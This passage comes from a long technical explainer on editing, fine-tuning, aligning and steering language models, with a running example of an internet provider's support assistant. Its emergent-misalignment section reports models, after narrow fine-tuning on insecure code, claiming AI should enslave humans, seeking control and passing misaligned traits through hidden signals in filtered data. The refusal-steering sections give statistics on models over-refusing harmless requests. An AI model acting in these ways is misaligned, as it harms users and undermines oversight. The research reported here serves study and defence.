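The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is dimensional collapse, where outputs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren and colleagues found this in every model they measured. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was over 100 million times the smallest. The second assumption is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and the third is that the directions stay the same from one edit to the next. If all three hold, edits that push the same way add up, and an $R$ of 0.002 could reach 2 after 1,000 edits.

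The assumption of fixed directions fails in practice. Ren and colleagues compared the ten main directions in layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means they still line up. The score fell to 0.27 after 20 edits with ROME but was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues argue that the shift in directions makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts.

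A large $R$ doesn't mean that the model has stopped working, however. After a single edit to Llama 3.1 8B with either ROME or AlphaEdit, $R$ was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in every layer listed. A model with one edit still answers questions, and the two methods behave very differently after more edits. MEND, which trains a separate network to produce weight changes, pushed $R$ above 1 in at most 0.34% of directions with its first edit but had ruined the model by the tenth.

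Ren and colleagues also found that reliability fell as $R$ rose over successive edits. The correlation was −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Both quantities change as edits accumulate, so even the strong correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other. The analysis explains how a local edit could have wide effects, but $R$ doesn't predict which methods will fail.

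### From one edit to 1,300

The experiments are better evidence. Ren and colleagues tested weight editing and retrieval on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length, and checked some results on Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 14B. The models had to write whole answers, and another language model compared these with the correct ones. Many earlier studies fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked only whether it predicted each next token. This method makes edits look more successful than they are.

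For sequential editing, the researchers applied one edit after another to the same model. On Llama 3.1 8B, reliability changed like this, in percent:

| Method | 10 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | About 1,300 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 73 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 74 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| SCR | 97 | 91 | 85 | 84 |

Both methods failed abruptly as the number of edits grew. ROME's score fell from 43% after 20 edits to 2% after 50, and MEMIT's fell from 71% after 500 edits to zero after 1,000. The models also lost abilities unrelated to the edited facts. On five sets of mathematics problems, the reasoning model averaged 53.5% before editing and 50.7% after ten ROME edits, but it solved none of the problems after 100 edits.

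AlphaEdit held up much better. After 100 edits, the same model still averaged 53.1% in mathematics. But the method worked only on some models. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, its reliability under sequential editing was close to zero with both settings Ren and colleagues tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing one setting from 10 to 1 lowered reliability from 67% to 37%.

Reasoning models created another difficulty because they could abandon an edited answer while reasoning. After researchers edited one to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, it began with "Dagobert?" but then switched to Clovis I. A model edited to name Maria Lind might likewise return to Paul Berg. The false facts in these tests probably make this more likely, since they contradict much else that the model has learned.

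SCR had the highest average score in nearly every comparison, but three of the paper's five authors also created SCR, so a test by another team would be valuable. Weight editing sometimes did better on reliability, a narrower measure. With one edit at a time on Qwen3 14B, ROME's reliability was 68%, compared with 49% for SCR. If Northline only ever needs to change one fact, the collapse under sequential editing is not a reason to avoid ROME.

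After a single edit, ROME's weakness is portability. On Qwen3 14B it scored 5%, compared with 35% for SCR. The edited model could name the new chief executive but could rarely use that fact to answer other questions.

### Reading the locality scores

These are the scores on all four criteria after Llama 3.1 8B had received the full set of edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
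|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit's locality score was 8.4%, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model. Ren and colleagues define locality as giving the same answer as before, but here they counted correct answers, and the unedited model got most of these obscure questions wrong. AlphaEdit therefore lowered the score by about two-fifths, which is serious but less severe than 8.4% alone suggests. SCR scored 16.0%, close to the unedited model.

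ELKEN, a test with easier questions, gives clearer results. It uses news-like events that each change several facts, much as an appointment changes both who runs Northline and where Maria Lind works. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7% on its locality questions. After all the edits, the score was 20.0% with AlphaEdit and 50.9% with SCR.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to unrelated questions stayed the same word for word. After sequential editing, only 1.3% did with AlphaEdit and 46% with SCR. SCR is supposed to pass such questions to the model without adding a fact, so it may often have added one by mistake. GRACE preserved every answer. It stores edits as activations and applies them only when a question produces nearly the same activation as the original one, which also makes it almost useless for paraphrases, as its generalization score shows.

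Ren and colleagues gave the edited models the same retrieval system to test whether SCR does better on the other criteria only because the model can read the answer in its input. AlphaEdit with retrieval reached 81.9% reliability but only 26.8% portability, whereas the unedited model with retrieval reached 84.4% and 46.4%. Editing the weights had made the model worse at reasoning from a fact in its input.

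### Editing time and answering time

Weight edits are slow to make but add nothing to the time it takes to answer a question. Retrieval has the opposite problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ren and colleagues measured these times in seconds:

| Method | Time to add a fact | Time per answer, 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.07 | 0.83 |
| SCR | 0.00 | 1.75 |

SCR adds 0.92 seconds to every answer, including the great majority that have nothing to do with the chief executive. A single AlphaEdit edit takes 14 seconds, so it saves time overall after 16 questions. A thousand edits take almost four hours and save time overall after about 15,300 questions. A busy support line would receive that many within days, so speed is an advantage of weight editing.

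These answers were at most 50 tokens long, and the delay would matter less for longer ones. With 100 stored facts instead of 1,000, an answer still took 1.67 seconds, so most of the delay must come from the extra model run and the longer input rather than from searching the file.

Editing times also vary by method. On Llama 2 7B, He and colleagues measured 9.7 seconds per fact for MEMIT, 12.0 for ROME and 16.1 for AlphaEdit. MEND took 0.28 seconds but requires training a network beforehand. None of these figures includes checking the edited model. If Northline tested the model's mathematics, politeness and knowledge of routers after every edit, the checks would take much longer than 14 seconds.

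### Fine-tuning after an edit

A company that edits a model may later fine-tune it for another purpose. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods, and found that edits often don't survive fine-tuning. The success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA training on common-sense questions. For 1,000 MEMIT edits on the older GPT-J, it fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning.

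The starting figure of 93.2% is surprising because Ren and colleagues reported a near-zero success rate for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. The two teams used different versions of the model and different evaluation procedures. The gap between their results is a reason not to rely on any single success rate.

AlphaEdit's edits were usually easier to erase than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes to directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without penalty. Another possibility is that training changes the key. If earlier layers start to produce a different $k$ for "Northline", the edited matrix no longer receives the input it was edited for. This would fit their strange finding that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all of them.

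Northline should therefore fine-tune for formality first, edit facts afterwards, and repeat the edits whenever it trains the model again. A sentence in SCR's text file does not need to be redone after training, but Northline should check that the newly trained model still uses it properly.

### Fine-tuning as a way of adding facts

Fine-tuning can also add the fact itself. It does badly in many comparisons, but Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, argue that researchers have configured it badly. One common baseline, FT-L, computes the training loss only on the final token of the answer, which is a poor way to teach a model a paragraph. Xiong and colleagues compared choices of loss, layers, weights and chat format, and called the best combination FT-UKE.

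They tested it on facts written as free text, such as a press release about Maria Lind's appointment. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on one of their two datasets. Most scores measure word overlap with the desired text. Locality scores measure overlap with the unedited model's own answers to unrelated questions, so the unedited model scores 100 here.

| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Unrelated questions |
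|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.8 | 25.9 | 63.1 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 |

ROME and AlphaEdit were designed for short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and they barely learned the longer texts. AnyEdit, an editing method made for free text, learned them almost perfectly, but fine-tuning handled paraphrases much better. Fine-tuning changed unrelated answers more than AnyEdit did on this dataset, but less on the other one.

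These results come from adding each text to a fresh copy of the model. FT-UKE kept its lead when Xiong and colleagues added several texts in one batch, but neither test covers a thousand separate updates, where catastrophic forgetting could become a problem. For a few announcements a year, ordinary fine-tuning with sensible settings is worth trying before any specialised editing method.

### Storing facts as changes to activations

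RILKE is a middle course between editing weights and retrieving text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, freeze the model and train a small module for each new fact. The module changes the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh).$$

In this formula, $R$ is a matrix that picks out a few directions, and is unrelated to the relative change above. The module replaces the activation's coordinates in those directions with $Ah + b$ and leaves the others unchanged. If $R$ picks the first of two numbers, $A$ is zero and $b$ is 5, then (2,1) becomes (5,1). Training adjusts $R$, $A$ and $b$ until the model gives the new answer. Training also adds random noise to the activation so that the module works for paraphrases, which produce slightly different activations.

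RILKE saves the activation for each training question as an index. When a user asks a question, RILKE compares the new question's activation with the saved ones. If the closest match is above a similarity threshold, RILKE switches on the module for that match. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. Similar facts can share a module to save memory.

Sequential editing seems to ruin models because new facts accumulate in the same weights, which this method avoids. Liu and colleagues report high success rates, good results on paraphrases, little loss of general ability and modest memory use. However, each fact still requires some training, and the server has to support changes to activations.

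The selection step could also pick a fact that doesn't apply to the question. Liu and colleagues show that paraphrases produce more similar activations than unrelated questions do, but a question about Northline's head office is neither a paraphrase nor unrelated. RILKE also has no equivalent of SCR's third step, in which the model reads the candidate fact and can reject it.

### When retrieval fails

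Retrieval depends on finding the right sentence. When SCR fetched only the most similar fact from a file of 1,000, it was 76% reliable on Llama 3.1 8B. Fetching five facts raised reliability to 91%, but fetching ten lowered it to 88%. The test questions closely matched the wording of the stored facts, but users' questions may not. For example, a customer who asks "Who do I write to if support ignores me?" may need the chief executive's name without using any word that leads the retriever to it.

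The model can also pick a fact that it should ignore. On a second set of edits, about well-known people and places, SCR lowered Llama 2 7B's locality score from 29.7% to 11.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 30.2% to 28.4%, so a more capable model may be better at ignoring such facts.

A model may not draw the right conclusion even when the right sentence is in its input. SCR's portability of 46% was far above that of any weight-editing method, but most questions that required a further step were still answered incorrectly. To say where Northline's chief executive studied, the model must combine the retrieved name with information about Maria Lind in its weights. If that information is missing, Northline must also store where she studied. The model may also answer from its weights instead of the retrieved text and continue to name Paul Berg.

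Finally, someone has to maintain the file. If Maria Lind leaves in two years and Northline adds a sentence naming her successor without deleting the old one, the retriever will find both, and nothing in either will show which is current.

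## Alignment training and steering for safety and character

Making an assistant safe affects how it handles requests that nobody could list in advance, whereas changing a chief executive's name affects the answers to only a few questions. A Northline customer who has forgotten a router password should get help resetting it, but one who wants to get into a neighbour's router should get a refusal. A fixed steering vector for refusal pushes both replies the same way. Alignment training can teach a model to tell the two requests apart, because it adjusts the weights using judgements about replies to many different requests. The result is a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each situation.

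### Reward and drift in RLHF

In the last stage of RLHF, developers adjust the model to earn high scores from the reward model without changing too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. In simplified notation, it is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_0\big).$$

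Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the model's reply, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that reply. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over a dataset of requests and the model's own replies. The model in training gives a reply the probability $p(y\mid x)$, and the reference model, a frozen copy normally saved after SFT, gives it $p_0(y\mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is the average of $\log(p/p_0)$ over the model's replies, so it grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward.

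The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model being trained could drift into strange text that happens to score well, or give the same high-scoring reply every time.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a formal or a casual reply, and the formal reply has a reward of 1 and the casual reply 0. The best policy is then formal 73% of the time with $\beta$ = 1, 88% of the time with $\beta$ = 0.5, and almost always with $\beta$ = 0.1.

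### The DPO loss

DPO uses the same formula in reverse, to work out what reward a given policy implies. One term in that calculation is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both replies to a request and cancels when they are compared. What remains depends only on how far training has changed the probability of each reply, which the formula measures with $g(y) = \log\big(p(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)\big)$. The loss is

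$$-\,\mathrm{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y^+) - \beta\,g(y^-)\big)\Big].$$

This time $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over a dataset of comparisons, $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training starts with the model identical to the reference, so both values of $g$ are zero, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ = 1, doubling the preferred reply's probability and halving the rejected one's raises $\sigma$ to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.22. Pairs the model ranks wrongly affect the weights most.

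Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm) and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO's weakness is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that DPO can't explore behaviour outside its dataset, whereas PPO keeps generating new replies and scoring them.

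### What training keeps in memory

PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward from an unfinished reply. A newer method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), avoids the critic by comparing several replies to the same request with one another. The critic matters for memory because it needs 16 bytes per parameter, like any network in full fine-tuning, while a frozen network needs only 2. The last column applies those figures to a case where every network has 9 billion parameters:

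| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Text generated during training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model, critic | Reward model, reference | New replies at every step | 324 GB |
| GRPO | Model | Reward model, reference | Several new replies per request | 180 GB |
| DPO | Model | Reference | None | 162 GB |
| Difference of means | None | Model | None | 18 GB |

The real totals are higher, because they include activations, but developers can lower them with LoRA or a smaller reward model.

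Generating replies also takes time, though not always most of it. In the PPO runs that *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) timed, a step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation, 160 for updating the model and 151 for updating the critic. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports that one GRPO run took 26 hours on four A100s, or 104 GPU-hours.

DPO can take much less computation. If Northline had 1,200 pairs of 300-token conversations, training the model would take about $6N$ operations per token and running the reference model another $2N$. The total would be 51,840 trillion operations, or about seven minutes of A100 time at 40% of peak speed. This is 24 times the computation for a difference of means alone, but only about four times the computation for a difference of means plus the search for a layer and strength.

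### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector can respond to the situation if something switches it on and off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one direction to detect a kind of request and another to change the reply. Their method, CAST, computes

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the refusal vector, $c$ is the condition vector and $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$. The cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, measures how much of the activation that part accounts for. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

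Suppose $c$ = (1,0), $\alpha v$ = (0,2), and steering adds $\alpha v$ to an activation when the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto $c$ is above 0.5. The activation (3,4) has the projection (3,0) and a similarity of 0.6, so it becomes (3,6). The activation (1,4) has a similarity of 0.24, so it doesn't change.

Lee and colleagues built the condition vector by generating 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and contrasting them with ordinary instructions. They built the refusal vector by combining 100 instructions with 100 response openings such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me". Each vector is the direction in which the centred activations varied most. Software then searched for the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and the search takes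 up most of that time. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the request, so detection adds no computation for later tokens.

They tested seven models on 450 new harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Each cell gives the percentage of refusals without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
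| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

With the vector always on, most of these assistants would be useless. CAST kept most of the gain on harmful requests and refused few harmless ones. For comparison, the alignment-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones with no steering.

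Developers can combine conditions, for example so that the model refuses requests for either legal opinions or health advice. They can also reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything outside one subject. Northline might use this to limit its assistant to questions about internet service, although Lee and colleagues found that this approach worked better for subjects that differ sharply from the rest.

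### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The harmless requests in that test were easy to recognise, such as one asking for two countries that use the euro. A support assistant also gets questions like "How do I kill a process on my router?", which share words with dangerous requests.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested this harder case in October. They collected 50 harmful requests that each model had actually answered, then generated 29 variations of each one. Nineteen kept the harmful intent in other words, languages or spellings. Five kept the structure but asked for something harmless, and five used the harmful words in a harmless question. The cells again give refusals without steering, with the vector always on, and with CAST:

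| Model | Harmful requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 1.4 / 33.2 / 17.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 0.8 / 36.8 / 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 2.9 / 52.2 / 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 1.2 / 71.6 / 23.2 |

CAST was still more selective than an always-on vector, but it refused up to 29% of the similar harmless requests. This problem didn't show up in general knowledge tests. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by only 0.07 points.

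Two newer methods that vary the strength of steering often did better. On Gemma, AdaSteer refused 87.6% of harmful requests and 13.3% of similar harmless ones. On Qwen, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% and 5.8%, but on Llama it refused 26.2% of the harmless requests, mostly because of their structure. A developer would therefore need to run this kind of test on every model.

A flat refusal is also not always the best reply, so *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make models decline, explain why and suggest something safe. It builds its refusal vector using only harmful requests, subtracting activations on requests the model answered from activations on requests it refused. This helps separate refusal from the presence of a harmful topic.

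### Persona vectors during and after training

Steering can also change the results of training. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are contrastive steering vectors, like those of CAA, for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used them to monitor changes in a model's character and to control it.

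One way to suppress a trait is to subtract its vector while the model writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. Suppose that matching some flattering training examples requires a sycophancy reading of 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they add the missing 4. If the vector adds 3, the weights need to add only 1, and the reading is 2 once the vector is removed.

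Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserved refusals (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*). They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The next table shows the trait scores after training with the strongest preventative steering. It also shows the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after training without and with steering.

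| Model | Sycophancy score | Attack success, sycophancy data | Hallucination score | Attack success, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Preventative steering reduced both traits, but usually by less than a developer would want. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as steering strength varied, and replies stayed coherent. An internal method can therefore improve the result of an external one with little loss of general knowledge.

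The effect on refusals was much less predictable. The hallucination vector barely reduced hallucination in Llama but cut successful attacks by almost two-thirds. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering counteracted this. The sycophancy vector made Llama slightly easier to attack on HarmBench but slightly safer on a different test. The researchers ran each setting only once and didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain in safety could be excessive caution.

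Subtracting the vector after training pushed every trait score below 6%, but this doesn't show that the method is more powerful. The scores are not comparable because Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which had never learned the traits from the fine-tuning data. Subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength also lowered the coherence of Llama's replies to 40%, a serious failure. Tang and colleagues didn't measure MMLU for this method.

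*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from very early in the training of Apertus-8B could still steer the final chat version. Some traits are harder to capture. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes one that the standard procedure couldn't extract, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked.

### Emergent misalignment

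Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the examples have nothing to do with character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, but the effect was almost absent in weaker models.

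Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Training on secure code did not produce emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, say for a security course. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content.

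Filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* used a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 to generate sequences of numbers, removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Stopping training early doesn't look like a simple remedy either. Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through training and did not find a point where stopping would have kept the coding performance but avoided the misalignment.

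Later studies have complicated earlier findings on emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, trained models on unusual but harmless preferences. It classed 5.9% of coherent replies as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, similar to the 4.0% that another team had found with insecure code. Such low rates are therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired malicious intent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reversed the misalignment, but much of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for reply length.

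The kind of misalignment varies too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that insecure code tended to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. A single misalignment score would hide this difference.

### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on bad examples in any field shifts it towards a reckless one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found indirect support for this, because the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

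Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. The differences for four unrelated fields, including code and sport, lay largely in the same few directions.

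Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model without the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the misalignment.

Preventative steering and Nadaf's method have a similar purpose but change the activations in opposite ways. Preventative steering supplies the trait so that the model doesn't need to learn it, while Nadaf's method makes the directions unavailable so that training can't use them. Nadaf's method has a serious drawback, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. A company that wanted to teach a model a new skill while protecting its character would need a method that separates the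 two better.

The results also come from one model, and the best-known control failed on it. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the control, an educational version of the same code.

### Restoring refusals after later training

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without giving a model a new character. For example, training reasoning models on long solutions to mathematics problems often makes them more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that such training masks the earlier safety behaviour rather than erasing it. When they disabled neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safe replies, the models refused more often. Disabling a random 20%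 of neurons had no such effect.

Disabling those neurons permanently would damage the reasoning, so their method, SafeReAct, uses the damaged model only as a guide. It trains a LoRA addition to reduce two distances:

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i(x_{\text{harm}}) - h_i^{\text{safe}}(x_{\text{harm}})\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \lVert h_i(x_{\text{task}}) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{task}})\rVert.$$

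Here $h_i$ is the model's activation at layer $i$, and the loss uses every fifth layer. On harmful requests, training moves the activations towards those of the damaged but safer model, which is also given a reminder to avoid harmful content. On reasoning tasks, training keeps them close to those of the original model. Training starts with all the weight on the safety term and ends with equal weight on both terms.

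Li and colleagues compared this with SafeChain, which fine-tunes the model on about 50,000 safe answers with written-out reasoning. Each cell gives results for the original model, SafeChain and SafeReAct:

| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Accuracy, GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 33 / 27 / 0% | 88 / 63 / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 45 / 8 / 1% | 92 / 71 / 91% |
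| OpenThinker 7B | 43 / 9 / 0% | 93 / 79 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 23 / 7 / 0% | 94 / 81 / 94% |

SafeReAct needed 300 training steps on one A100, less than a tenth of the training resources SafeChain needed. It raised refusals of harmless requests by at most two percentage points. In a medical model, it cut harmful answers from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%.

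The near-zero rates probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to decide which neurons to disable. On XSTest, which they didn't use to choose neurons, harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. This is still a large improvement and suggests choosing internal targets can make further training cheaper and less damaging.

### Using several protections together

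A developer can apply both alignment training and steering to the same model, using one to catch the other's failures. Dung and Mai (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025) point out that the benefit depends on whether the two methods fail in the same cases. If training and a conditional vector each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same requests. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many failures are shared.

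Steering may help in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models often represent a request in such a language as harmful but answer it anyway. Its method takes a steering direction from widely spoken languages, adds it when a classifier detects a harmful request, and removes it when the request is harmless. The method needs no second model to screen requests.

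## Vision-language models and image generators

A Northline customer might send a photo of a router and ask why the internet isn't working. Suppose the photo shows no Ethernet cable, but the assistant replies that the cable is plugged in correctly. Researchers call this a visual hallucination, because the vision-language model has described something that isn't in the picture. The reply sounds plausible, so the customer may look for the fault somewhere else.

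### How text can override the picture

A vision-language model adds two parts to a language model. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a projection network converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many hallucination experiments, represents a picture as 576 of these image tokens. From there on the process is ordinary text generation, which Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, write as

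$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(V, X, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $V$ stands for the image tokens, $X$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the reply so far. The image has no priority in this formula. In training on text, the language model learned that routers usually have cables, so after "The router is connected by a" the word "cable" is likely whatever the image shows.

Anand and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities with and without the image tokens. The difference shrank as the reply grew longer, so the model was relying less on the picture and more on its own earlier words. In one example, descriptions produced with two existing remedies for hallucination still mentioned a horse and a cow late in the text, though the picture showed an empty snowy landscape.

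*Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for each token of a finished answer. The picture hardly changed the probability of most tokens, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total effect. In the router reply, for example, the picture should affect "cable" but need not affect "the" or "is".

### Training, decoding and steering on the same tests

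Zhang and colleagues also compared four remedies on the same models. The first is preference training with DPO on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of model-written answers. The second, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), compares the model's predictions for the original picture and a distorted one. The other two, VTI and TLVS, steer activations. VTI uses fixed vectors, while TLVS, the researchers' own method, varies the steering strength from token to token.

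The table gives accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture, and on HallusionBench, which has harder questions about pictures. The two middle columns are calculated from captions for COCO, a collection of photos with labelled objects. They show the share of captions that mention an absent object, and the recall, which is the share of labelled objects that the captions mention. All figures are percentages.

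| Model and method | POPE accuracy | Captions with an absent object | Recall | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unmodified | 85.1 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 45.7 |
| VCD | 84.5 | 47.8 | 82.7 | 46.4 |
| DPO | 86.4 | 43.2 | 76.4 | 51.3 |
| VTI | 84.8 | 35.8 | 76.8 | 44.1 |
| TLVS | 89.8 | 31.2 | 82.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unmodified | 86.9 | 24.0 | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| VCD | 86.0 | 29.8 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
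| DPO | 87.2 | 13.4 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| TLVS | 87.3 | 12.0 | 83.9 | 63.2 |

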